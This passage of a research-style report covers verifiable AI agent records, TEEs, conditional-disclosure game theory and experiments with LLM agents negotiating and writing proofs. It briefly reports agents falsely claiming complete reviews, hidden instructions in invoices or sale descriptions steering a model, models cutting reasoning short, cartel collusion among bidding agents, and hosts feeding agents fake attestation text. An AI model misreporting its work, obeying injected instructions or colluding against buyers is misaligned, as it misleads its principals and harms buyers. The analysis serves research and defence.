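| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

The programs each ran in less than 20 milliseconds, but proving the whole run took 162 seconds. The appendix lists a constant proof size of 150 to 250 KB, but the measured size grows by about 250 KB per step. At that rate, a proof after 100 turns would be about 25 MB. The proof probably grows because the test used a format that bundles earlier proofs together instead of compressing them.

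The evidence about outside data is weaker than Lin and colleagues claim. Their protocol, as they describe it, checks the web session inside the virtual machine but includes no notary, so the machine that runs the agent could forge a reply. The face check has a similar weakness, because anyone who can read the stored template could submit it in place of data from a new photograph. A notary would fix the first problem, and a camera that signs its images could help with the second. Even then, the proof would cover the agent's own program and the origin of the model's reply, but not the model's computation.

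### TRACE and hardware-signed records

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took over the governance of TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a standard for attested agent records (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). The security company OPAQUE developed the standard with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. A TRACE record links the environment in which an agent ran, the software, the policies that applied, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used.

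The record relies on a signature from the machine's hardware rather than the agent's assurance. Under the IETF standard that TRACE follows, the machine running the agent supplies the evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party, such as the buyer, decides whether to accept the result. TRACE also uses a draft standard for public logs, which make it harder to change or withdraw a record later.

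TRACE addresses the lack of attested records that Wang and colleagues found two months earlier, and a common format would mean that each pair of firms doesn't have to invent its own. Developers downloaded the reference software nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, though downloads don't show how many agents use it. Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, says that if firms adopt TRACE widely, they can limit what agents do and prove how the agents behaved.

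That is too strong for firms that distrust each other. TRACE uses AMD's memory encryption, among other technologies, so forged attestations and security holes in the software can undermine its records too. If an agent calls an outside service, the agent's machine can record the request and the answer, but not whether the service did what it reported.

### Correct execution and good judgement

Suppose the steel company overcomes all these problems and proves that a particular model, with particular instructions, read all 40 invoices and answered "no coke". The proof can be valid even if the answer is wrong. For example, one invoice might list coke as "metallurgical fuel", and the model might fail to recognize it. An invoice might also contain hidden instructions to ignore fuel purchases, which the model then follows.

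A proof doesn't reveal motives either. If somebody trained the model to favour one supplier, the proof shows only that the model produced the answer. Song explicitly says that a proof of inference doesn't cover false information from outside tools or a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short.

The model's written reasoning can't establish which inputs affected its answer. Wang and colleagues point out that this reasoning is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind the answer. It may cite an invoice the model didn't use, or omit a memory the model acted on. Repeating the run with the same random choices but without invoice 17 can show that the answer depended on that invoice. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the invoice, or another invoice may have led to the same answer.

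Records are much better at exposing false claims about actions than at showing how good a model's judgement is. In the file-review experiment with twelve models, the log was enough to refute agents' false claims that they had done a complete review. Evidence about a model's judgement has to come from testing the model, for example on invoices with known answers. A proof of inference can then show the buyer that the model that passed those tests also read the steel company's invoices.

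## When conditional disclosure makes agreement possible

In the examples so far, the supplier wanted to prove a fact while keeping the data behind it private. Sometimes the private data is itself for sale. Suppose an engineering firm has found a way to make hydrogen with less electricity and offers the method to the steel company. The steel company can't judge the method's value until it sees the method, and once it has, it no longer needs to pay. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) described this problem, which economists call Arrow's paradox.

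The usual remedies are patents and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). A patent publishes the method, and an inventor who relies on an NDA has to notice a violation and then prove it in court. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups which found that many investments never happen, possibly because founders fear imitation.

A zero-knowledge proof about the method solves only part of the problem, because the buyer has to know what to ask. In one of Stephenson and colleagues' examples, a buyer expecting a forklift gets proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, but receives an elephant. The proof can also reveal part of what is for sale. For example, a rival that learns a cheaper process exists knows which research is worth funding.

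### Releasing the idea and the payment together

Stephenson and colleagues propose that AI agents inspect the idea and negotiate inside a TEE:

1. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the idea.
2. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent.
3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either declines or time runs out, it deletes the session.

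In the model, the idea is worth $\omega$, a number between 0 and 1, if the buyer invests in it. At first only the seller knows $\omega$. On its own, the seller could earn a fraction $\alpha$ of $\omega$. Without a TEE, the buyer could take whatever it saw, so the seller shows nothing and earns $\alpha\omega$, and the buyer earns nothing.

For the price inside the TEE, they use Nash bargaining, which picks the price $P$ that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal:

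$$(P - \alpha\omega)(\omega - P).$$

The maximum lies halfway between the least the seller would accept, $\alpha\omega$, and the most the buyer would pay, $\omega$:

$$P = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\omega.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the seller's share is $(1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7$. An idea worth 0.5 then sells for 0.35, which is 0.15 more than the 0.2 the seller would get alone. The buyer also gains 0.15, the rest of the idea's value.

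Stephenson and colleagues call this the unique equilibrium, which is slightly too strong. Not using the TEE is also an equilibrium, because using it takes both parties and neither can gain by opting in alone. A more practical difficulty is that the buyer's agent has to judge the idea inside the TEE, where it can test software or a dataset but can't run a hydrogen plant.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

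Given the attacks on TEEs since 2025, a valuable idea stored in one would be a tempting target. The seller can split the idea among TEEs from several providers, so that any $k$ shares are enough to reconstruct it and fewer reveal nothing about it. Whether $k$ providers would collude to steal it depends on what they would gain.

Let $V$ be the value of the secret and $q$ the probability that somebody detects the theft. If nobody does, each provider gets $V/k$. If somebody does, each loses $C$ in business and penalties. Collusion doesn't pay if

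$$(1-q)\frac{V}{k} \le qC, \quad\text{or}\quad V \le kC\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If each provider independently has a chance $p$ of giving the theft away, all $k$ escape with probability $(1-p)^k$. Then $q = 1-(1-p)^k$, and the limit is

$$V \le kC\,\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{(1-p)^k}.$$

Stephenson and colleagues assume that larger conspiracies are easier to notice than this, and replace the exponent $k$ with $k^2$. With their estimates of 0.5% for $p$ and \$7.5 billion for $C$, the limits are:

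| Providers needed for a theft | Chance of detection | Largest safe value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5% | \$38 million |
| Three, detected independently | 1.5% | \$341 million |
| Three, with exponent $k^2$ | 4.4% | About \$1 billion |

The limit is proportional to $C$, and \$7.5 billion is a generous estimate of $C$. It values the whole future market for confidential cloud computing at \$37.5 billion, divides that by five providers, and assumes that one detected theft would destroy a provider's entire business in this market. If the loss were \$10 million, three providers could safely hold a secret worth only about \$1.4 million, even with the exponent $k^2$. The limit applies to the total value of everything one breach would expose, so 200 secrets worth \$10 million each would exceed it in every row. The limit doesn't apply to an employee or intruder who steals the secret but bears none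 of the provider's losses.

In the model, a seller whose idea is worth more than the limit can stay within it by revealing only part of the idea, and both sides still do better than with no sale. Partial disclosure works for a dataset, but half of a manufacturing method may be worth nothing.

### Agents that get the price wrong

In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the buyer's agent tries to offer exactly the agreed share but makes a random error. The seller's agent rejects any offer below that share, so half of all deals fail, however small the errors are. If the error is positive, the buyer overpays, but never pays more than its budget. This budget equals the price of the best possible idea, which is 0.7 in the example, so the buyer can lose at most 0.2 on an idea worth 0.5.

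When the seller's share is 0.6, the buyer comes out ahead on average as long as errors stay below 0.4 without a budget cap, or 0.6 with one. They conclude that the arrangement is surprisingly robust. But the same calculation for a share of 0.7 gives 0.30 without a cap and 0.36 with one, so the cap adds little. For errors as large as twice the seller's share $\theta$, the buyer's average gain is

$$\frac{6 - 11\theta}{24},$$

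which is negative for any share above 6/11. At 0.7, the buyer loses 0.07 on average. With errors this large, the buyer gains only if the seller could earn less than about 9% of the idea's value alone.

The model also assumes that errors are random, but the seller writes the description that the buyer's agent reads and can try to cause errors in its favour, for example by including hidden instructions. A budget cap limits the buyer's loss here too, but the errors no longer average out to zero.

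### Forgetting as a commitment

Deleting a failed negotiation forces the buyer's agent to forget. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, ask what else changes if players can verifiably forget. Game theorists usually assume *perfect recall*, meaning players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun add one move to a game, which is to take an imaginary "pill X". The pill leaves the payoffs unchanged, but a player who takes it can no longer tell certain past events apart. The other players see that the player took it and can adjust their choices.

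To address Arrow's paradox, the buyer pays into escrow and then inspects the information. If it doesn't want the information, it gets its money back only after taking the pill, which makes it forget the information. The buyer can also require the seller to take the pill after a sale, so that the seller can't sell the same secret again.

Forgetting can also help a seller that would otherwise use what it learns about a customer. Suppose a customer needs one item today and another tomorrow, and values each at the same amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seller that remembers a purchase today will raise its price tomorrow. The customer expects this and is therefore less willing to buy today.

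| | Seller remembers | Seller forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Price today | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Price tomorrow | 0.60 after a sale, otherwise 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Seller's average revenue | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Customer's average gain | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.775 | 0.75 |

Schlegel and Sun compare only the seller's revenues, which are higher with forgetting. The customer's gain, calculated from the same prices, falls by more than the seller's revenue rises, so forgetting makes the two of them worse off in total here.

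Forgetting can also give one side an advantage in bargaining. In another example, a carpet seller asks \$10,000 and a buyer offers \$4,000. Each waits, hoping to convince the other that it is too stubborn to give in. If the buyer takes a pill that makes it forget how long they have been haggling, it can keep waiting without being worn down, so the seller accepts \$4,000. This removes the delay but gives the buyer \$8,000 of the \$10,000 total gain. If the seller could take the pill too, both might wait forever. However, forgetting can also protect against threats. If the shopkeepers in a town collectively forget whom the local mafia has killed, the mafia gains nothing by killing to build a reputation.

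Software can forget what it has learned if it runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that deletes its data, but this works only if no copy exists elsewhere. If a shop's agent deletes a customer's data but the shop's bank statement lists the customer's payments, the shop still has a record of the customer. Some hardware attacks also make a processor read old data as if it were current, which could undo a deletion.

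### Disclosing only to those who reciprocate

If suppliers can prove their emissions at no cost, the cleanest one has a reason to do so. The next cleanest then does the same to avoid looking worse than it is, and so on, until buyers assume the worst of any supplier that stays silent. This process, which economists call *unraveling*, can fail if the evidence reveals more than the supplier's emissions.

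*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight. Only Country 2 knows how strong its army is. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could then attack.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting a war. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that Country 2 is strong. Country 1 does best on average by offering 0.2. A weak Country 2 accepts this, but a strong one expects $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$ from war and fights. Suppose also that Country 1 gains 0.1 and Country 2 loses 0.3 if an attack on the weak point succeeds, while Country 1 loses 0.2 if the attack is misdirected. Country 1 won't attack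 if it has to guess between two possible locations.

| If Country 2 is strong | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, so they fight | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Inspection, an offer of 0.6, then an attack on the weak point | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Inspection after Country 1 has committed to offer 0.7 and not attack | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Country 2 refuses an unconditional inspection, even though both countries would prefer the outcome in the last row to war. Country 2 needs a way to disclose its strength only if Country 1 has bound itself first.

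DiGiovanni and Clifton give every player a *commitment device*, which can read the other players' devices before it acts. The device follows these rules:

- It discloses its owner's private information only to players whose devices are the agreed ones.
- If all devices are the agreed ones, it carries out the agreed plan.
- If one player has submitted a different device, it joins the others in punishing that player.

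They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others punish it. This includes every such outcome that is efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. When punishing a player that deviates, the others share information with one another but not with that player. If they had already told it everything, as in an earlier scheme with unconditional disclosure, it could use their secrets to escape much of the punishment.

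The result goes further than earlier ones because nobody can lie. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller can lie about their price limits, generally no pricing rule makes them trade whenever both could gain, unless an outsider subsidises the trade. If the buyer could verify the seller's minimum of 55 and the seller could verify the buyer's maximum of 70, they could agree on the midpoint, 62.50.

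But a price limit is harder to verify than a meter reading. The buyer's agent can prove that its instructions contain a limit of 60 even if its owner would pay 70. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that users commonly misreport information to mediators, or even to their own agents. The theorem also assumes that the players start with the same beliefs about each other's possible secrets and share a trustworthy source of random numbers. It shows that good outcomes are possible but doesn't guarantee that players will choose them, because a split that leaves one side with almost no gain is also an equilibrium.

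The devices must also avoid a loop in which A discloses if B does and B discloses if A does. DiGiovanni and Clifton offer a program that simulates the other players' programs and, with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each level of simulation, discloses or cooperates without checking further. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most about 2% of the highest possible payoff when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At that setting, a run would take about 10,000 levels of simulation on average, each starting new calls to the other programs, so the program is far from practical.

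*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that agents may be unwilling to reveal their strategies or source code, and that independently built commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to take out information another agent refused to disclose. The box is similar to the TEE in the NDAI model.

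Without such conditions, being able to disclose evidence can leave a party worse off than having none to show, as *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds for some equilibria. In the situations the paper studies, a counterpart that knows everything leaves the other side with no gain, much as a buyer who knows that the seller's floor is 55 can offer exactly 55.

Information can also lose its value when both sides have it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two rivals each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1, and share it if both find it. If only one rival knows the right place, it gets 0.75 on average. If both know, each gets 0.5, the same as if neither knew. In another game from the paper, revealing part of the information helps one side, but revealing all of it doesn't.

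### Committing to rules that nobody sees

Sellers may also want to hide the rules of a sale. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe once gave his lawyer a secret minimum price to find out what a publisher would pay for his work. If the publisher bid at least that much, it would pay the minimum rather than its bid, so it had no reason to bid less than the work was worth to it. The lawyer leaked the minimum, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

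Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, retell this story and show how to do without the lawyer. Suppose a seller's secret price is 6, or 110 in binary. The seller commits to each digit separately, and the buyer then states that the item is worth 4 to it. To prove that its price is at least 5, or 101, the seller proves that the first digit is 1 and that at least one of the other two is also 1, without showing which. The buyer learns only that the price is above 4. If the buyer's value had been 6 or more, the seller would have opened the commitments and sold the item for 6.

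Some rules give buyers a reason to lie, so the seller also has to prove that its hidden rules don't. For example, a seller might charge $s_1$ for a 50% chance of getting an item and $s_2$ more for the other 50%. The buyer states a value $v$ for the item. It gets the first half if $v/2 \ge s_1$, and then the second half too if $v/2 \ge s_2$. If $s_1 = 40$ and $s_2 = 20$, a buyer who values the item at 70 gets nothing if it tells the truth, because 35 is less than 40. If it claims 80, it gets the item for 60 and gains 10. Canetti and colleagues show that telling the truth is always best for the buyer exactly when $s_1 \le s_2$. The seller can prove this inequality in zero knowledge before the buyer states a value.

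The general theorem covers any rules that a program can describe, with any number of players. For honest parties, the work grows only slightly faster than if the rules were public. The simple examples rely on discrete logarithms, but the general construction can instead use *learning with errors*, a lattice problem.

The buyer still has to state its value openly. A seller that learns the item is worth 4 to the buyer could return with an offer of 4, and a buyer that expects this will state a lower value. The seller therefore has to rule out later offers, or let an agent handle the sale and then verifiably forget the buyer's value. Canetti and colleagues also note that their method can prove only that rules meet conditions somebody can state precisely, not that they respect the spirit of a law. The method also doesn't help a buyer choose between two sellers with hidden rules, since both sets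 of rules may be honest but one may be much more expensive.

### Replacing the mediator with a protocol

Some mediators have to keep the players' information private as well. Suppose two delivery agents want to use the same loading bay. Each can yield or insist, with these payoffs for A and B:

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A insists** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

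A mediator picks one of the three cells other than (0, 0) at random and tells each agent only its own move. If A hears "yield", B is equally likely to yield or insist, so A gets 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. If A hears "insist", it knows B will yield, and it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Both agents therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. If they tossed a public coin to decide who insists, each would average 4.5. The improvement depends on the mediator not telling either agent the other's move.

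In 2000, Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed that two agents can replace such a mediator with a cryptographic protocol. The agents jointly draw a pair of moves, and each learns only its own. One agent learns its move first and could quit before the other learns its own. The other can then insist, which leaves the quitter with a payoff of at most 2. Following the drawn move gives an average payoff of at least 4, so neither agent gains by quitting.

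For larger groups, Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern proved in 2006 that players with private channels and reliable deadlines can replace a mediator if there are more than $3(k+t)$ of them. Here $k$ is the number who may collude for profit and $t$ is the number who may behave in any way. With 17 players, $k+t$ can be at most five. The protocol's designer doesn't need to know what the players want.

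Incentives can also make a protocol harder to run when several agents hold shares of a secret and each wants to learn it but would prefer that the others didn't. Halpern and Vanessa Teague showed in 2004 that if everyone knows when the last round will be, the agents have no reason to send their shares. A 2006 protocol by Dov Gordon and Jonathan Katz mixes real rounds with fake ones that look the same until the agents have exchanged shares. If an agent withholds its share, the others stop. If learning the secret alone is worth 2 to an agent, learning it together is worth 1, and not learning it is worth 0, the agent does better by sending its share when fewer than half of the rounds are real. But if one agent secretly values learning it alone at 20, fewer than one round in 20 can be real, or that agent will gain by withholding.

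Canetti and colleagues warn that protocols that hide the players' information give the players extra moves, which they can use to threaten each other. Canetti and colleagues' own protocol avoids this because each player sends only one message, its stated value.

### Threats and collusion

A mediator with its own interests can do more harm than Goethe's lawyer. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 70, an auctioneer who can see both can invent a bid of 99 and collect 29 more. Sun and colleagues describe a similar problem on blockchains, where whoever decides the order of transactions can see a large purchase coming, buy first, and sell after the purchase raises the price. They also warn that an agent could bribe a mediator to vouch for false information about the agent, because no single agent could prove the deception.

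Agents still compete over how to split the gains when secure commitments replace the mediator. Suppose the seller whose floor is 55 proves that its agent can't accept less than 69.99. The buyer's best response is to pay that price and gain one cent. But if the buyer has also proved that its agent can't pay more than 55.01, there is no deal, although 15 was available to share. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which learning agents proposed contracts that gave them nearly all the gains from cooperation. They expect agents to compete to commit first, for example by blocking the others' messages.

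The forum post *Boomerang* proposes a partial remedy for such races. Commitments become binding only after a mandatory delay, at the end of which each party can confirm or withdraw its own, depending on what the others decide. The buyer and the seller could then both withdraw their extreme demands. But this works only if everyone uses the protocol, because an agent that can bind itself elsewhere without a delay still has the advantage.

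Collusion also becomes easier. Suppose five suppliers agree to bid at least 90 for contracts they could fulfil for 55. Such cartels often break down because each member can win more business by secretly bidding 85. With verifiable conditional commitments, each agent can bind itself to bid 90 as long as the other four do, and inside a TEE they can arrange this without leaving a record. The result is efficient for the five suppliers in DiGiovanni and Clifton's sense, which doesn't count the buyer who pays the higher price. The deal Schlegel and Sun use to illustrate their solution to Arrow's paradox, in which a spy sells the KGB a list of American agents, would also harm outsiders.

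Canetti and colleagues suggest that firms could prove to regulators that their hidden rules comply with the law. A buyer could similarly require each bidding agent to prove that its bid doesn't depend on messages from competitors. This would catch a cartel that colludes through the agents, but not one in which the agents' owners privately agree on a price of 90 and enter it as their minimum.

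## Tests with language-model agents

The theory of conditional disclosure assumes that agents recognise a guarantee and act on it. In the NDAI model, for example, a TEE deletes the seller's idea if the negotiation fails, so the seller's agent should reveal everything. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models behave this way.

### Revealing an invention

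In each test, a language model acted as a seller's agent with an invention to sell. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details, and the model wrote one reply. Every prompt summarised the NDAI proposal, including its warning that real TEEs aren't perfectly secure. It also told the agent to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. Only the evidence about the agent's surroundings varied:

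- *No TEE*: the prompt stated that the agent was not in a TEE and that its messages might leak.
- *Claim*: the prompt stated that the agent was in a TEE that would erase a failed negotiation.
- *Pass*: the prompt made the same claim and required the agent to call an attestation tool, which reported a valid, up-to-date Intel TDX machine running the expected program.
- *Fail*: the prompt was the same as for *Pass*, but the tool reported a failed attestation.

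Bottazzi and Park ran ten models on ten inventions, five times in each condition, for a total of 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared each reply with a list of the invention's confidential details and scored it from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

| Model | No TEE | Claim | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
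| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Mean | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

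A claim of security without attestation raised mean disclosure by 0.142, even though anyone could have written it. Adding a passing attestation raised disclosure by only another 0.023. After a failed attestation, every model disclosed less than when it was told in the prompt that there was no trusted execution environment (TEE).

Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. The small average effect of a pass depends heavily on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the older models. Both had a median score of zero after a pass, so at least half of each model's replies revealed nothing. They may have distrusted the attestation or handled the tool call badly. For the other eight models, mean disclosure rose from 0.39 with a claim to 0.54 with a pass. Dropping two models after seeing the results isn't a fair test, but the difference shows that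 the overall average is a poor guide to how any one model behaves.

*Pass* and *Fail* are the cleanest comparison because the prompts were identical. All ten models disclosed more after a pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gap, 0.724. GPT-5.2 came closest to full disclosure after a pass, but it disclosed almost half of the invention after a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed only a quarter of the invention even after a pass, which protects the secret but could lose the sale.

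Bottazzi and Park also calculate how much of a model's response comes from the attestation and how much from the claim. With $d$ as mean disclosure, their index for a passing attestation is

$$\frac{d_{\text{pass}} - d_{\text{claim}}}{|d_{\text{claim}} - d_{\text{no TEE}}| + |d_{\text{pass}} - d_{\text{claim}}|}.$$

The index runs from −1 to 1 and measures the attestation's share of the change in disclosure, not the size of the change. GPT-5.2 scores 0.09, because the claim had already produced most of its response, and GPT-4o scores −0.81. Grok 3 has the highest score, 0.97, but its disclosure rose only from 0.176 to 0.281, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent will disclose enough to make a deal.

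### What the disclosure scores leave open

Disclosure is an imperfect measure of what a model concludes about its surroundings. An agent might accept that the TEE is secure and still withhold details as a bargaining tactic, especially in its first reply. It might also disclose a lot because models tend to answer questions. GPT-5.2 disclosed a lot even when the prompt warned of leaks. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, so it scored its own replies when the same model was the seller. Stronger models released since March 2026 may respond differently.

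The agents did not run in a TEE, and the attestation results were invented text. Bottazzi and Park argue that this doesn't undermine their findings, because a model can judge its surroundings only from the text it receives. They also point out that in a real TEE nobody outside could read the replies to score them. Putting a judge inside the TEE and releasing only the scores might solve that problem.

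Every agent that disclosed more after a pass was wrong about where it was running and had no way to find out. A dishonest host could exploit this weakness by supplying the same reassuring text. It is safer for the seller's own software to check the hardware's signature before sending the invention to the agent, as a key broker does. The seller could then instruct the agent to disclose everything. The experiment didn't test that instruction because its prompts left the decision to the model.

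### Fewer alliances in Diplomacy

The disclosure experiment grew out of two earlier attempts to measure the benefits of protected negotiation. Bottazzi and Park first built a prototype matchmaking app that revealed two people's private profiles only if they were compatible. They abandoned it as a benchmark because the profiles varied too much to score consistently.

Bottazzi and Park then had language models play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal with no element of chance. The players negotiated as usual in one version, while in the other they could negotiate secret pacts in an NDAI zone, which would keep their plans from leaking if they failed to agree. Players with this protection formed fewer and weaker alliances, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They also exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly.

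Bottazzi and Park suspect that the players didn't recognise the protection, so they went on to study disclosure. The disclosure experiment makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it used a different task. The extra rules might also have distracted the players from negotiating, or secrecy might have made it easier to refuse a pact without offending anyone. Bottazzi and Park don't report the number of games or the size of the difference, so the comparison is a reason for caution but can't be used to estimate the effect.

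### Bargaining and bidding under fixed rules

Agents can also miss out on a protocol's benefits by bargaining badly. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) presents negotiation rules for the A2A and MCP protocols, which define how messages travel but do not ensure that a negotiation is fair or efficient.

In the basic task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other values A at 1 and B at 2. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their joint value is 400. Splitting each good evenly looks fair but gives only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

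Albayaydh and Zhao compared free conversation, structured messages, and structured messages with runtime checks. In the third condition, a program between the agents returns any message that breaks a rule, such as an offer after the deadline. It flags and forwards messages that are legal but suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one. They ran 30 trials per condition with each of two Meta models, using the same model on both sides.

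| Model | Condition | Agreements | Share of best joint value, when they agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 27 of 30 | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| | Structured | 30 of 30 | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| | Structured and checked | 30 of 30 | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 28 of 30 | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| | Structured | 30 of 30 | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| | Structured and checked | 30 of 30 | 82.8% | 5.8 |

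The structured messages made little difference to how often the agents agreed. Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts of Llama 3.1's three failures in free conversation and found that two were agreements their software had missed. Llama 3.1's deals were hardly better than an even split, and even Llama 4 Scout left about a sixth of the possible value unclaimed.

The runtime checks mainly made results more consistent. Albayaydh and Zhao report this effect for both models, but it is clear only for Llama 3.1. With 30 trials, Llama 4 Scout's drop from 6.6 to 5.8 could easily be chance. The checks can't detect manipulation in a message that follows all the rules. Albayaydh and Zhao didn't measure how much time the checks add or how much the agents' offers revealed about their private values.

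The models differed most in a sealed-bid, second-price auction in which three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. This kind of auction is *strategy-proof*, meaning that no bidder can do better than to bid its true value. The agent that valued the item at 90 won every trial. With Llama 4 Scout, the winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With Llama 3.1, it was exactly 90 in only one, and ranged from 75 to 100 with an average of about 89.

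If the second-highest bid is 65, any bid in that range wins at the same price, so these errors cost nothing. But a bid of 75 would miss a gain of 10 if a rival bid 80, and a bid of 100 would win at a loss of 5 if a rival bid 95. A company might introduce this problem by switching models, and would not notice it if it monitored only who won.

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's theoretical guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to language-model agents. The theory guarantees only that an honest bid is best, and a model may still miscalculate or ignore this. Llama 4 Scout may have achieved its perfect record just by repeating the number in its prompt, so the record doesn't show that it understood the auction. When honesty is the best strategy, the owner can avoid the risk of a wrong bid by having ordinary software submit the value.

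In another task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and only one of 24 trials succeeded. Albayaydh and Zhao found that their planned comparison had failed because all conditions would have used the same strict instructions. They also ran out of computing quota, so this result is weak evidence about how well larger groups negotiate.

### Language models as provers

An agent must be able to follow a proof protocol to convince another agent with it. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 100 true claims to prove. The verifier was always a fixed program, so the results show how well models act as provers but not as verifiers. Because every claim was true, the results also don't show how often a model would try to prove a false one.

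The simplest 36 tasks required one message, such as a schedule of flows through a network and evidence that no larger flow was possible. Another 40 required an exchange over one or more rounds. For example, the prover had to show that no relabeling of points could make two networks identical. The verifier secretly picked one of them, shuffled its labels and asked the prover which it was. If a relabeling could make the networks identical, the prover could only guess, and would get 24 such questions right with probability $2^{-24}$, or about one in 17 million. The exchanges also included sum-check and GKR, protocols that many succinct proof systems use. The last 24 tasks used existing software for checking mathematical proofs, programs and logic problems.

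Each agent could write and run code, but had only ten minutes and one attempt per task.

| Model | One message (36) | Exchange (40) | Existing checkers (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

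The remaining models scored between 31 and 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32 instead of 36 with different agent software, so the totals depend on the agent software as well as the model.

Many failures had little to do with mathematics. In the exchange tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made practical errors in 7 of its 16 failed runs, and Terra in 18 of 31. These errors included sending malformed messages and losing track of the protocol's state. In 8 of Sol's failures and 7 of Terra's, the agent found a suitable method but did not complete the proof.

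Advice on saving the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit raised Terra's score on the exchange tasks from 9 to 14. General hints about the mathematics left it at 9, while an explanation of how each problem was constructed raised it to 22. Being able to run code mattered even more. On 18 of the one-message tasks, Sol solved 12 and Terra 10 with code, but only two each without it.

Shu and colleagues deliberately chose problems whose solutions are hard to find. A supplier that wants to prove its emissions total already has the signed readings, so its task is much easier than the tested problems. But the practical errors could occur with any protocol, and a malformed message can end a negotiation just as a false claim can. So an agent should call tested proof software instead of writing the messages itself, as in Gopalakrishna's gateway for trading limits.

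### Agents that write their own contracts

Some researchers want agents to design the rules of their own interactions. In the interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes a project in which two agents negotiated a contract and wrote it as a *smart contract*, a program that a blockchain runs automatically. Marro calls the enforcement impossible to undermine. This claim is too strong, because the agents may make a mistake in the code, and a contract that pays on delivery still needs reliable evidence that the goods arrived. The interview includes no success rates.

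ARIA, which funded this project, is now funding a successor in which Marro and a team will test how well agents audit and verify cryptographic protocols. These tests would begin to measure how well agents perform as verifiers, a role Shu and colleagues gave to fixed code.

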